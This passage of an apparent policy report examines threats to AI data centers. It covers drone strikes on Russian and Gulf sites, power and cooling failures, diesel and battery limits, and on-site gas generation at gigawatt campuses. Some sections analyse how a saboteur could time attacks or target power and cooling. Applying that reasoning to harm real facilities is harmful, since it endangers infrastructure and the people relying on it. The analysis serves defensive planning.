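Both companies had planned for the loss of one site or zone at a time, which is sensible for accidents because they rarely happen in several places in the same week. An attacker can choose to hit a second site because the first has failed, and Yandex lost its spare capacity within four days. Attacks on several sites are a more serious problem for AI companies with only two or three very large campuses than for a cloud company with dozens of sites.

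The military circumstances of these strikes are harder to apply to a Chinese attack on US data centers. Iran and the Gulf states, like Russia and Ukraine, are close enough for large numbers of fairly cheap drones to cross between them. China is too far from Indiana or Tennessee for that. It would need either long-range weapons, which would mean open war with a nuclear power, or people already inside the United States. A covert team would probably care more about avoiding guards than destroying the building, so it might prefer to attack the power supply.

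There are small-scale precedents in the United States. American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor power equipment at data centers. It doesn't say that these attacks caused an outage. They fit the claim about easier targets better than the Iranian or Ukrainian strikes do, because the attackers had no military drones and chose equipment outside the protected halls.

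The strikes have had little effect on the international AI race so far. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The council still expects the attacks to set Russian AI back further, because Yandex's supercomputers use American-designed Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace. Ukraine also struck a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building, which suggests that an attacker can delay new capacity as well as interrupt current work.

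### Where to build and who bears the cost

The Gulf strikes have complicated plans to build AI data centers in the region. Stargate UAE, the best-known project, was originally planned as a ten-square-mile campus. Iran has explicitly threatened it, and the plan is now reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. A smaller campus would be a smaller target, but its power and cooling would need the same protection.

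Brookings concludes that reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defenses are costly and might not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect the power infrastructure that data centers depend on. It adds that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a data center's physical safety. A developer could keep its most important training work in its home country and use Gulf sites to serve customers in the region, which would reduce the harm from an attack but not its likelihood.

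The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insurance against these risks is becoming more expensive in the Gulf, and expects the region to remain risky for data centers even after the war. Customers may have to bear part of the loss. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to treat drone and missile attacks as events beyond its control, for which it accepts no liability. A company that rents computing under terms like these needs its own insurance or backup site.

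Governments and companies in the war zones have mostly tried to spread their computing across more sites. Ukrainian officials are moving equipment underground, transferring data to the cloud and relocating some infrastructure abroad. Russia's digital ministry began preparing reserve server capacity within a week of the first Yandex strike. Yandex is distributing its cloud across new, independent sites in Russia's regions and has turned on backups by default, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). These measures help a cloud service more than a training cluster, which works best with its chips close together.

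### Should data centers count as critical infrastructure?

In the United States, the strikes have added to a debate about the legal status of data centers. A 2024 presidential memorandum lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and assigns each one a federal agency that can set minimum security requirements. Data centers are not on the list, though they are on Britain's. They fall under several existing sectors, depending on what they do, and no single agency has to study the risks to them or lead the response to an attack.

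The American Security Project wants to make AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA. It also recommends federal security baselines and more money and staff for CISA. It notes that federal rules for government cloud services include measures against disloyal staff, but no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to an AI data center.

According to its own report, overlapping regulations already slow construction and leave the market with fewer, larger companies, which creates single points of failure. A new sector would bring another set of rules. If these replaced some of the existing ones, the reform could strengthen security and simplify the system, but if they were added to the existing ones, companies might build less of the spare capacity that would help them survive an attack.

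Designating data centers as a 17th sector would only partly protect their power and cooling. Inspections of data centers concentrate on the site, while other regulators oversee the utilities that supply it. The sector's agency wouldn't automatically gain authority over a power company's substation or a town's water system. The cross-sector authority that the think tank also recommends may therefore matter more to a campus's electricity supply than designation would.

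Designation also would not settle the US government's obligations to American data centers abroad. The think tank points out that no law defines the government's duty to protect privately owned sites like Amazon's in the Gulf, or determines who is liable when an attack disrupts them.

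## Accidental power and cooling failures at data centers

Drone strikes damage power equipment, cooling equipment and computers together, so it is hard to tell how much of an outage each kind of damage causes. Accidents make this easier to tell, because when a transformer catches fire or a chiller breaks down, the computers are usually undamaged at first and the outcome depends on the backup. The accidents of 2024 to 2026 suggest that data centers with full backup cope much better with losing grid power than with losing cooling.

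### Virginia: thousands of megawatts on backup power

On July 10, 2024, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed in the eastern United States. NERC's *Incident Review* explains that automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six faults in quick succession. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and many other states, says the event occurred in the area around Dominion, a Virginia utility.

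The data centers' own controls, not the utility, moved the load to backup power when they detected the dips in voltage. A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel instead of batteries, and their staff usually have to switch back by hand. Other sites have controls that count disturbances and keep the load on backup after several in a short time. NERC attributes most of the lost load to these counting controls. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours, which is roughly what the largest AI campus would need at full power.

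The event was in effect a large, unplanned test of the data centers' backup power, which seems to have worked. NERC reports no interruption to their computers, and Power Magazine notes that such an event doesn't show up as a problem in a data center's own logs. But NERC was investigating the effect on the grid, so it may have missed failures at individual sites. The load was also spread over many buildings with their own generators. An AI training site without a UPS for its chips could have stopped at the first dip.

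A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took a line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of the load on its system. Its operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC's standards allow 30.

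Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid." He thinks their controls are too sensitive to ordinary disturbances. But owners have an incentive to switch to backup early, because doing so protects expensive computers and has little downside for them. Six days before the event, FERC had ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for such loads by the end of 2026. PJM does not expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

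### The substation fire that closed Heathrow

Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that moisture had most likely entered the insulation around a high-voltage connection. Oil samples had shown a raised moisture level in July 2018, but the owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, hadn't dealt with it properly. By 12:24 p.m. on March 21, power had returned to all but two of the 66,919 homes and businesses that the local network supplied directly.

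Heathrow Airport was closed for most of March 21. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, reports that the closure affected more than 300,000 passengers and 1,350 flights. Three data centers also lost grid power, but NESO reports that they kept running on backup generators.

Heathrow still had enough electricity available from two other supply points, but some critical systems couldn't use it until engineers had reconfigured the airport's internal network, which Heathrow's own plans estimated would take 10 to 12 hours. A second grid connection likewise gives a data center little protection if staff need half a day to switch to it. Generators that start automatically can supply power during the switch, provided they work and have enough fuel.

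Backup power can still fall short, as it did in Yandex's substation outage the same month. The three London sites were probably also far smaller than a gigawatt campus, which would need many more generators to do the same.

NESO also found that network operators generally don't know which of their customers are critical national infrastructure, and that the rules for electricity supply give those customers no priority. Britain's 2024 designation of data centers as such infrastructure therefore did not by itself restore their power sooner.

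### When the backup is the problem

In October 2026, an underground cable failed outside a Google data center in London, cutting off the site's main power supply. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that power didn't return at once and that Google's cloud services had problems for about six hours. Customers included Royal Mail and several banks. Google blamed the cable fault and then a configuration error in the site's electrical controls. The cable fault alone should have been harmless, but the error in this operational technology caused it to become an outage.

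A power fault can also cause a cooling failure. Slides by Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research center, describe an incident in which the diesel generators started but an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) failed, which stopped every chiller and water pump. The computer rooms overheated, and staff began shutting down machines to reduce the heat. They restarted the computers once power and cooling had returned. At the time of the presentation, the staff didn't know why the UPS hadn't switched to the generators.

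Donnellan and colleagues found the same weakness in their survey, where 39 percent of operators who had suffered a major power-related outage named UPS failure among the most common causes, more than named any other. An attacker who cuts the grid supply can therefore cause an outage at a site whose backup has an undiscovered fault, but can't count on there being one. Without regular tests, the owner can't know whether the backup has such a fault either.

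### A cooling failure that halted global trading

CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest exchanges for futures and options, told clients on the evening of November 27, 2025, that its markets had halted. Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the cooling system at the CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, that houses CME's systems.

CyrusOne said its staff and contractors didn't follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the system. The first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, according to CME, and several chillers failed. The site's generators couldn't help because it never lost power. *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (Energy Connects, 2025) reports that trading stopped for more than 10 hours.

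CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 that morning, according to a confidential report described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). That was more than 16 hours before CME announced the halt. CME had a backup data center near New York but decided not to move there, because the available information suggested the outage would be short.

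Spare chillers don't protect a site from every fault. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* points out that these chillers can share controls, pipes, power supplies and operating procedures, so one mistake can disable several of them. CyrusOne has since changed its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and begun strengthening the equipment. The accounts mention failed chillers but no damaged servers.

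### Overheating at Amazon and CoreWeave

A longer failure began on May 7, 2026, when temperatures rose in an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia. At 4:20 p.m. Pacific time, customers' servers began to fail in growing numbers. Within an hour, Amazon had moved traffic for most of its services to other parts of the region. Restoring the cooling took 21 and a half hours, according to Pingoru's copy of the company's status messages. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that the trading platform Coinbase had problems for about seven hours.

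Amazon's engineers deliberately brought cooling equipment back in stages, then restarted the racks in stages. Early on May 8 they expected full recovery to take several more hours, and that afternoon they gave much the same estimate. Most servers recovered once the cooling did, but a small number remained impaired. Confluent's *Elevated error rates and latency on produce and consume operations* (2026), a status notice from a company that runs its service on Amazon's cloud, reports that some customers still had connection problems on May 12.

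The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia* notes that Amazon hadn't explained why the cooling fell behind. The company also didn't report any destroyed hardware, although the heat or the sudden shutdown may have damaged some of the servers that stayed impaired.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, provides a case closer to an AI cluster. Outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices, reports that part of the cooling failed at one of its eastern US sites on November 20, 2026, and that the company switched off some of its computers to reduce the heat. It also reports that another cooling fault at the site six days later affected liquid-cooled AI chips in one hall. A power incident had already disrupted services there from October 22 to November 3.

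The table also includes a July 2026 failure at a Google site in the Netherlands, for which ServerNews gives the duration.

| Site | What failed | Time to recover | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME, Illinois, November 2025 | Cooling | More than 10 hours | Several chillers failed |
| Amazon, Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling | 21.5 hours to restore cooling | None, but a few servers stayed impaired |
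| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Power and cooling | 14 hours 55 minutes | None |
| Google, London, October 2026 | Outside cable and site controls | About 6 hours | None at the site |
| CoreWeave, eastern US, November 20, 2026 | Cooling | 17 hours 39 minutes | None |

All four cooling failures lasted longer than either of the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine. After a cooling failure, staff have to repair the cooling plant, remove the built-up heat and then restart the computers gradually, which takes longer than closing a breaker to restore power. The comparison is rough because only failures that stop well-known services tend to become public.

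### How long cooling water can absorb the heat

When the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water in the pipes and tanks absorbs the chips' heat for a while. A simple formula gives the ride-through time:

t = mcΔT / P

*m* is the mass of the water in kilograms, and *c* is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree Celsius, about 4,186 joules. ΔT is the number of degrees the water can warm before the chips get too hot, and *P* is the heat the computers give off, in watts.

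If a hall produces one megawatt of heat and has 20 tonnes of water that can safely warm by 10°C, the water can absorb the hall's heat for about 14 minutes. It can take in 20,000 kg × 4,186 J/(kg·°C) × 10°C, or about 837 million joules, and the hall produces one million joules per second. Fourteen minutes is long enough to restart a chiller after a brief interruption, but much too short to repair one.

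The same 20 tonnes of water would last less than a second at a campus whose computers produce 1,037 MW of heat, as those at the largest campus do today. Cooling that campus for 14 minutes would take almost 21,000 tonnes, enough to fill about eight Olympic swimming pools. A large store of chilled water can give operators more time to respond, but it takes up space, and every doubling of the computing load halves the time it provides.

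The formula also assumes that the water circulates. If the pumps stop, heat can't reach the water in the tanks, and the only water that can absorb it is the coolant next to each chip. For example, if a chip produced one kilowatt of heat and its metal plate held 100 grams of water, that water would warm by 10°C in about four seconds. The metal also absorbs some heat, so the warming would take somewhat longer, but staff would still have no time to intervene.

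Air-cooled racks tolerate a loss of cooling better, because they produce much less heat and their fans keep mixing the hot air with the rest of the room's air after the chillers stop. Even a brief interruption of cooling can force the chips in dense AI racks to slow down or stop, according to TechRepublic's *Data Center Outages Are Less Frequent but More Expensive, Uptime Finds*.

Slowing the chips reduces *P*. If they produce half the heat, the water lasts twice as long. CoreWeave switched off some computers for the same reason, to leave more of the remaining cooling for the others. Operators can also put the pumps on a UPS, which keeps the whole volume of water available for cooling while the generators start.

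### Shutting down to save the chips

Amazon said its servers shut down automatically to protect the hardware when they exceed their operating temperature. A cooling failure that might otherwise have ruined thousands of chips therefore causes downtime instead. How much progress a training run loses depends mainly on how often it saves checkpoints.

Servers measure their own temperature and shut themselves down when they get too hot, which makes it much harder to destroy chips by overheating them. Hacking the cooling controls would therefore not necessarily defeat this protection. However, automatic shutdown does not stop a state that only wants to interrupt a rival's AI work for a day.

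Automatic shutdown doesn't protect against fire. In 2025, a lithium-ion battery ignited while workers were removing it from a South Korean government data center. Donnellan and colleagues report that the fire disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. They see lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems as a clear factor in the gradual rise in major data center fires, although the growing number of data centers may explain part of it. UPS batteries keep a site running through a power cut, but in rare cases they can do more lasting damage than the power cut would.

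### How often power and cooling fail

Statistics on how often data centers fail seem to conflict. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* bases its headline on data from the Energy Incident Register, which records such faults. But Donnellan and colleagues find that outages per site are becoming less common. In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, half of the operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74 percent in 2020.

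Both findings can be true, since total failures can rise while the typical site becomes more reliable if the number of data centers grows quickly, as it has. A power failure also doesn't cause an outage if the backup works. A state choosing one site to attack would care more about the Uptime Institute's rate, which suggests that the average operator is getting better at preventing faults from causing outages.

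Power problems caused 45 percent of operators' most recent significant outages in that survey, down from 54 percent a year earlier, though only 96 operators answered the question. Outages that become public are usually short, and 55 percent of those in 2025 ended within 12 hours. The share lasting more than two days has risen for two years in a row, partly because damage to fiber and undersea cables takes longer to repair.

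In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 92 percent of respondents said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. The most common mistake was failing to follow procedures, as happened at CyrusOne. Owners can reduce such errors with training and tests, which also help staff recover from sabotage but do less to prevent it.

Operators have paid less attention to threats from outside their sites. Of those who described their risk assessments, 83 percent said the assessments cover data center operations, but only 39 percent said they cover systemic risks from third parties. An operator that hasn't studied its utility's weaknesses may not know how long its fuel and cooling would have to last.

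The figures are of little use for judging AI campuses in particular. Donnellan and colleagues note that most of the very large training sites are new and vary greatly in design, and that how often they fail, and why, is not yet well understood. They also report that shortages have led some owners to buy second-hand or unproven electrical equipment, which people in the industry believe has already contributed to several failures.

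### Wear from AI's own power demand

The chips in a training run tend to calculate and exchange results in step, so a whole site's power demand can jump and fall within seconds. These swings wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems early. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, an August 2026 entry in a database of AI incidents, also lists disruption and higher costs, but it is an automated summary of news coverage and adds little independent evidence.

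In remarks that longform.social reposted, Uptime Institute analyst Bizo said that generators would be "highly stressed" unless batteries, capacitors or software smoothed out the swings in load. A large grid spreads these swings over many power plants, but a campus that has lost the grid has only its own equipment to absorb them. Generators that pass a test with a steady load might therefore perform worse when powering a training run.

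Owners can reduce the problem by pausing training during an outage and using the generators only for cooling, storage and an orderly shutdown. That would save the equipment, but the attacker would still have succeeded in interrupting training.

Wear also makes sabotage harder to recognize. If batteries and pumps regularly fail early, an operator has little reason to suspect a foreign state when another one breaks. A careful saboteur could go undetected for some time, but only by keeping the damage small enough to look ordinary.

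### How sabotage would differ from an accident

Accidents rarely disable the grid supply and the backup at once, and engineers design data centers on that assumption, but an attacker could try to disable both together. CoreWeave's three incidents in about five weeks show that one site can fail repeatedly without any known attack, but no one timed each failure to undo the previous repair.

Recovery would also be harder after an attack. Amazon's engineers had time to restore cooling carefully, and nobody was working against them. After an attack on the cooling controls, engineers would first have to make sure the intruder no longer had access, or the plant might stop again as soon as they restarted it. After a physical attack, police might keep repair crews away from the site, as the fire department delayed Amazon's staff in the UAE.

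The harm from a failure also depends on its timing. CME's failure began on the evening of a US holiday, when most of Wall Street was closed, and CyrusOne had noticed the trouble that morning. A saboteur could strike without warning during a heat wave, when the chillers are already working hard, or near the end of an important training run. Timing an attack to a training run requires knowing the developer's schedule, which outsiders can seldom learn without breaking in.

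## On-site generation at gigawatt campuses

Full backup keeps an ordinary data center running through most grid failures, but the largest AI campuses use too much electricity for ordinary backup to power them for long. Many of their owners are now building power plants on site, mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, so the plants often replace the grid instead of backing it up.

### How four large campuses get their power

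| Campus | Main power supply | Grid connection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Grid, with 360 MW of gas turbines on site | Yes | Probably running in full |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Gas turbines, with a permit for about 1,200 MW | New, reportedly almost 1,000 MW | Running and expanding |
| Meta, Louisiana | Ten gas plants that the utility is building | Yes | First 1,500 MW due in late 2027 |
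| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 400 MW of gas plants, plus nuclear contracts | None for the gas plants | Gas plants due by the third quarter of 2026 |

OpenAI uses the Abilene campus, which the developer Crusoe built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 1, with 824 MW of computing capacity, and that the grid substations are complete. Crusoe finished the gas plant in January, according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks power and data center projects. If cooling and other overheads add 20 percent to the computers' demand, the gas plant can supply a little over a third of the campus's full load.

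Crusoe called the turbines "primary and backup power" in its permit application, as Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus* reports. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* reports that the company later said they were only for backup, although its permits allow continuous use. The developers have since applied to add 41 turbines. Crusoe has also ordered 29 turbines with a combined capacity of nearly 1,000 MW without saying where they will go. If most of them go to Abilene, the campus could run entirely on either the grid or its own plant.

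Before Colossus 2 had a grid connection, its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), ran it on gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts about 59 temporary turbines there in mid-May, with a combined capacity of about 1,300 MW. That month, the civil rights group NAACP sought an emergency injunction to shut them down, and the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

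SpaceXAI is now replacing the temporary turbines with a permanent plant. In July it agreed to remove 69 of them (Nguyen 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for 41 permanent turbines in November (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). By then SpaceXAI had installed eight converted jet engines (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines to power Mississippi data*).

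On November 29, Elon Musk wrote that a connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that runs the regional grid, would add almost a gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found no confirmation from TVA, whose board had approved only an unspecified load of more than 100 MW in August. Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live.

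With the new connection, Colossus 2 could for now have two power supplies, each nearly able to run the campus alone. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the campus's computing capacity will grow from 946 MW to 1,531 MW in early 2027. Adding 20 percent for overheads, the campus would then need about 1,840 MW, more than either the permanent gas plant or the grid connection could supply alone. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, has promised that the company's own plant will be the computers' "primary source" of power, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

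Meta is relying on a utility, Entergy, to power its Louisiana campus. TensorFeed's *AI infrastructure*, an online dashboard, lists a planned capacity of up to 5,000 MW for the campus and ten gas plants that Entergy is building to serve it. A utility can draw on its other power plants if one fails, but the campus still depends on the utility's lines and control systems. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Entergy has backed away from promises that its other customers won't pay for the new infrastructure.

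Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio has the most substantial nuclear plans of the four. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, the main Cleanview report, describes a deal with the power company Vistra for 2,100 MW from existing plants and another with the reactor developer Oklo for a 1,200 MW site that might open around 2030. But the power plants that Meta's partner was building in 2025 and 2026 burn gas. A campus that contracts with a distant reactor also still depends on the grid to deliver the electricity.

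A more ambitious nuclear project, Fermi America's planned Texas campus, has stalled. It would have up to 17,000 MW of generation, including four large reactors, but the reactors are years away from permits and the first 2,000 MW would come from gas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June that satellite images had shown no noticeable construction for months. It said Fermi couldn't raise the money to build because the campus had no tenant.

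### How much new capacity will have its own power

The latest forecast, from the energy data company Enverus, is that on-site plants will serve 22,500 MW of new American data center demand between 2026 and 2030, or about 36 percent of the capacity added (Haubert 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*). The industry calls such plants "behind the meter" because their electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

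Thomas counts 59 projects with about 90,000 MW of planned on-site generation, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Only about 2,000 MW was running in mid-2026, most of it at SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites. Another 1.2 percent of the total was under construction, and 60 percent existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas expects between 5,000 and 13,000 MW to be running by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits and construction delays.

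The estimates use different totals, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Enverus forecasts what companies will build by 2030, while Thomas adds up what they have proposed, with no common deadline. S&P Global estimates that on-site plants will meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030, a lower share than Enverus forecasts. All three estimates imply that most new capacity will still rely on the grid, although on-site power is more common among the largest campuses.

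### Why companies don't wait for the grid

In the part of Virginia with the most data centers, connecting a new one can take seven years, according to Thomas. Ohio's largest utility refused new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied the effect on its lines. In Texas, large customers waiting to connect had requested about 226,000 MW by November 2025, almost four times the total at the end of 2024. Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026) reports that in many countries the existing grid can't meet the industry's demand within five years.

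Waiting for a grid connection costs a data center operator much more than generating electricity on site. S&P Global puts the full cost of on-site power at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what a large customer typically pays a utility. That adds at least $700 million a year for a campus drawing a constant gigawatt. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year, so opening a gigawatt campus one year earlier could bring in $10 billion or more.

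Thomas's reasons don't include protection from sabotage. One concerns reliability, since a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator respond to power shortages by disconnecting customers that use more than 75 MW. A campus with its own plant could keep running through such a cut. Even so, S&P Global expects most sites to move to the grid eventually because it is more reliable and costs less. Meta's El Paso campus, for example, will operate without a grid connection for its first five years, after which the local utility may connect the plant.

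A campus designed to open quickly can end up with little spare power. The temporary turbines at Colossus 2 could produce about 1,300 MW in May, and by August the campus would have needed about 1,135 MW at full load. That margin could cover a few broken turbines but not the loss of the whole plant. Developers usually plan for one or two machines to fail at a time, which is easier with small turbines and engines. If twenty 20 MW turbines supply a campus, one breakdown removes 5 percent of the power, but if a single 400 MW turbine supplies it, one breakdown removes all of it.

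Developers can accept more of this risk at training campuses because a training run can resume from a checkpoint. The computers most important to AI development may therefore have the least backup.

### A day of diesel for a gigawatt

Running a gigawatt campus for one day takes 24 gigawatt-hours of electricity:

1 GW × 24 hours = 24 GWh = 24 million kWh

A large diesel generator produces about 3.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from each liter of fuel:

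24 million kWh ÷ 3.7 kWh per liter ≈ 6.5 million liters

This is about 1.7 million US gallons a day. If a tanker truck carries 30,000 liters, the campus needs about 216 deliveries a day, or one every seven minutes. The owner could store enough fuel for the first day or two, but a longer outage would require ongoing deliveries, and the owner might have to compete with hospitals and water plants for trucks. At about 1,240 MW, today's largest campus would burn roughly 8 million liters a day.

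The number of generators needed also makes diesel an awkward backup for a campus's entire load, though it is practical for part of it. Supplying a gigawatt would take 334 generators of 3 MW each, not counting spares. Floodlight reports that Abilene's initial permits cover 62 diesel generators, which former air-pollution regulators already consider far more than such permits were meant for.

Batteries have a similar problem with scale. A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, each about the size of a shipping container, at SpaceXAI's Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. Company and utility executives have called it the country's biggest battery. If each unit stores as much energy as those planned for Meta's campus in Bowling Green, Ohio, the installation holds about 2.8 gigawatt-hours when full, which would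 supply a gigawatt for less than three hours. Supplying a gigawatt for a full day would take more than 6,000 such units.

Operators also use these batteries during normal operation to smooth swings in a training run's power demand. S&P Global (2026) lists this among five uses of batteries at data centers, along with reducing the need for diesel backup. A battery used this way may not be fully charged when the power fails.

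The practical choice is to protect the most important parts of the campus and let most of the training stop. Microsoft has already done this at the site where it left the AI chips without backup power. An operator can give priority to:

- The storage and network equipment that hold the models and save the run's progress.
- The pumps and control systems needed to remove the remaining heat and shut down safely.
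- The computers that serve paying customers, if there is enough power left.

Stopping the training chips also removes most of the heat, so the cooling plant needs much less power. If the remaining equipment used a tenth of the normal load, the generators would burn about 650,000 liters of diesel a day, which 22 trucks could deliver. Keeping that equipment running would protect the models and make a restart easier.

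### What an on-site plant changes for an attacker

A campus that doesn't use the grid wouldn't lose power if a hacker disrupted the local utility or if a distant transmission line were damaged. The kind of access Volt Typhoon gained at American utilities would be useless against it, unless the intruder also got into the company that runs the on-site plant. But an attack on a plant that serves only the campus would harm fewer people outside it, which might make a state more willing to attempt one.

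A campus that generates its own power from gas depends on a steady supply of it. Gas is harder to store on site than diesel. At a typical efficiency for small turbines, generating a gigawatt for a day takes more than 6 million cubic meters of gas, and storing that much would require special tanks and equipment to liquefy it. Most plants therefore rely on pipelines, which, like transmission lines, usually belong to another company.

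A planned Stargate campus in New Mexico shows how much on-site generation depends on fuel supply. In April 2026, Oracle and the site's developer decided to replace the planned gas turbines and diesel generators with up to 2,450 MW of fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Earlier that year, the state had blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the power plant. Thomas expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening date. A regulator caused the delay, not a saboteur, but the fuel cells would depend on gas deliveries just as the turbines would have.

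Damaged turbines could take years to replace because new ones are in short supply. The Institute for Progress wrote in early 2025 that GE Vernova, the world's largest manufacturer of gas turbines, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Thomas found that some buyers of the largest models must wait until the early 2030s. Developers have instead bought refurbished aircraft engines, and Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment.

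Small mobile turbines are an exception if the owner can get them. GE says crews can install one of its 35 MW models in 14 days, and a company with many similar units can move some from a less important site. The mix of equipment that makes these campuses inefficient could therefore help them recover from limited damage, though it would help much less after an attack on the whole plant.

The owner also takes on work that a utility would normally do. The plant has its own control systems, which must coordinate dozens of engines or turbines with batteries and a rapidly changing load. These systems may be newer than the utility's, but their operators have had less time to learn how they fail. A plant that never connects to the main transmission grid probably falls outside the federal cybersecurity standards.

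On-site power also puts more of the campus's essential equipment in one place. Covert sabotage should be harder, because an attacker would have to approach a site the owner guards instead of a remote substation. But a missile or drone attack could damage the computers and their power supply together, and the power plant, like the cooling plant, is easy to see in satellite images. On-site generation therefore probably protects better against hackers who break into a utility's systems than against an openly hostile military.

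### Krejsa's case for modern energy equipment

Krejsa argues that modern energy equipment could make the grid easier to defend: batteries, on-site generation, smart inverters (which convert power from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid) and software that coordinates many small power sources. Much of the existing grid is old equipment that utilities later fitted with digital controls. The newer systems were designed around software from the start, so manufacturers could build in security features and update them as threats change.

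Krejsa also argues that if many small sources supply an area, operators can isolate a fault and keep the rest running, which reduces the risk that one failure will spread. He points out that solar, nuclear and geothermal plants need little or no refueling. An attacker can't stop them by interrupting daily fuel deliveries.

Today's AI campuses have only some of these advantages. Their batteries and small engines are modern and divide the load among many machines, but most of their electricity comes from gas, which must be supplied continuously. Several hundred engines on one site also aren't distributed in Krejsa's sense, because they share a location and a fuel supply. His argument applies better to a future campus with nuclear, geothermal or solar power than to the campuses now under construction.

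Krejsa acknowledges that much of the equipment that would make the US grid more defensible comes from China, the country the United States most needs to defend it against. He considers batteries an especially hard case because they contain enough software to pose a risk, the grid increasingly depends on them, and their supply chains often run through China. He also warns that the companies installing modern equipment tend to be smaller and know less about security than traditional utilities.

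Some evidence supports his concern. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) says that "backdoors," or hidden means of access, periodically turn up in Chinese-made energy components, and cites a May 2025 Reuters report about rogue communication devices in Chinese inverters. A hidden device could let someone interfere with the equipment, but finding one doesn't show that China's government put it there or planned to use it.

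Avoiding all Chinese parts would be slow and expensive. Krejsa suggests the United States could tolerate Chinese dominance in simple components while developing other sources for those that matter most, such as batteries. He wants large technology companies to use their purchasing power to demand better security from suppliers. That seems practical for a campus owner who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on batteries, but less so for a small developer who buys whatever is available. The federal order of August 2026 on foreign grid equipment could force buyers to use fewer Chinese parts, depending on how strictly the Energy Department applies it.

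### Comparing the defenses

Owners can strengthen a campus's power supply in several ways, which protect against different kinds of failure.

| Defense | Most useful when | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Second grid connection | One line or substation fails | A regional blackout can disable both |
| Batteries | Power is out for seconds or a few hours | They run down long before major repairs are finished |
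| Spare equipment | Repairs would otherwise wait for a factory | The campus stays down until crews install it |
| Second campus | The whole site is out of action | It needs enough free chips |

A second grid connection works best if it follows a different route from the first and can take over quickly, but it can be expensive. SpaceX says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades to build a campus in Arizona, according to Voltgrid News, though that would be for the site's main supply and not just a spare connection. For a campus with its own gas plant, one grid connection may be a better investment than another set of turbines, because the two supplies are less likely to fail together. They aren't fully independent in a region where the grid also runs mostly on gas.

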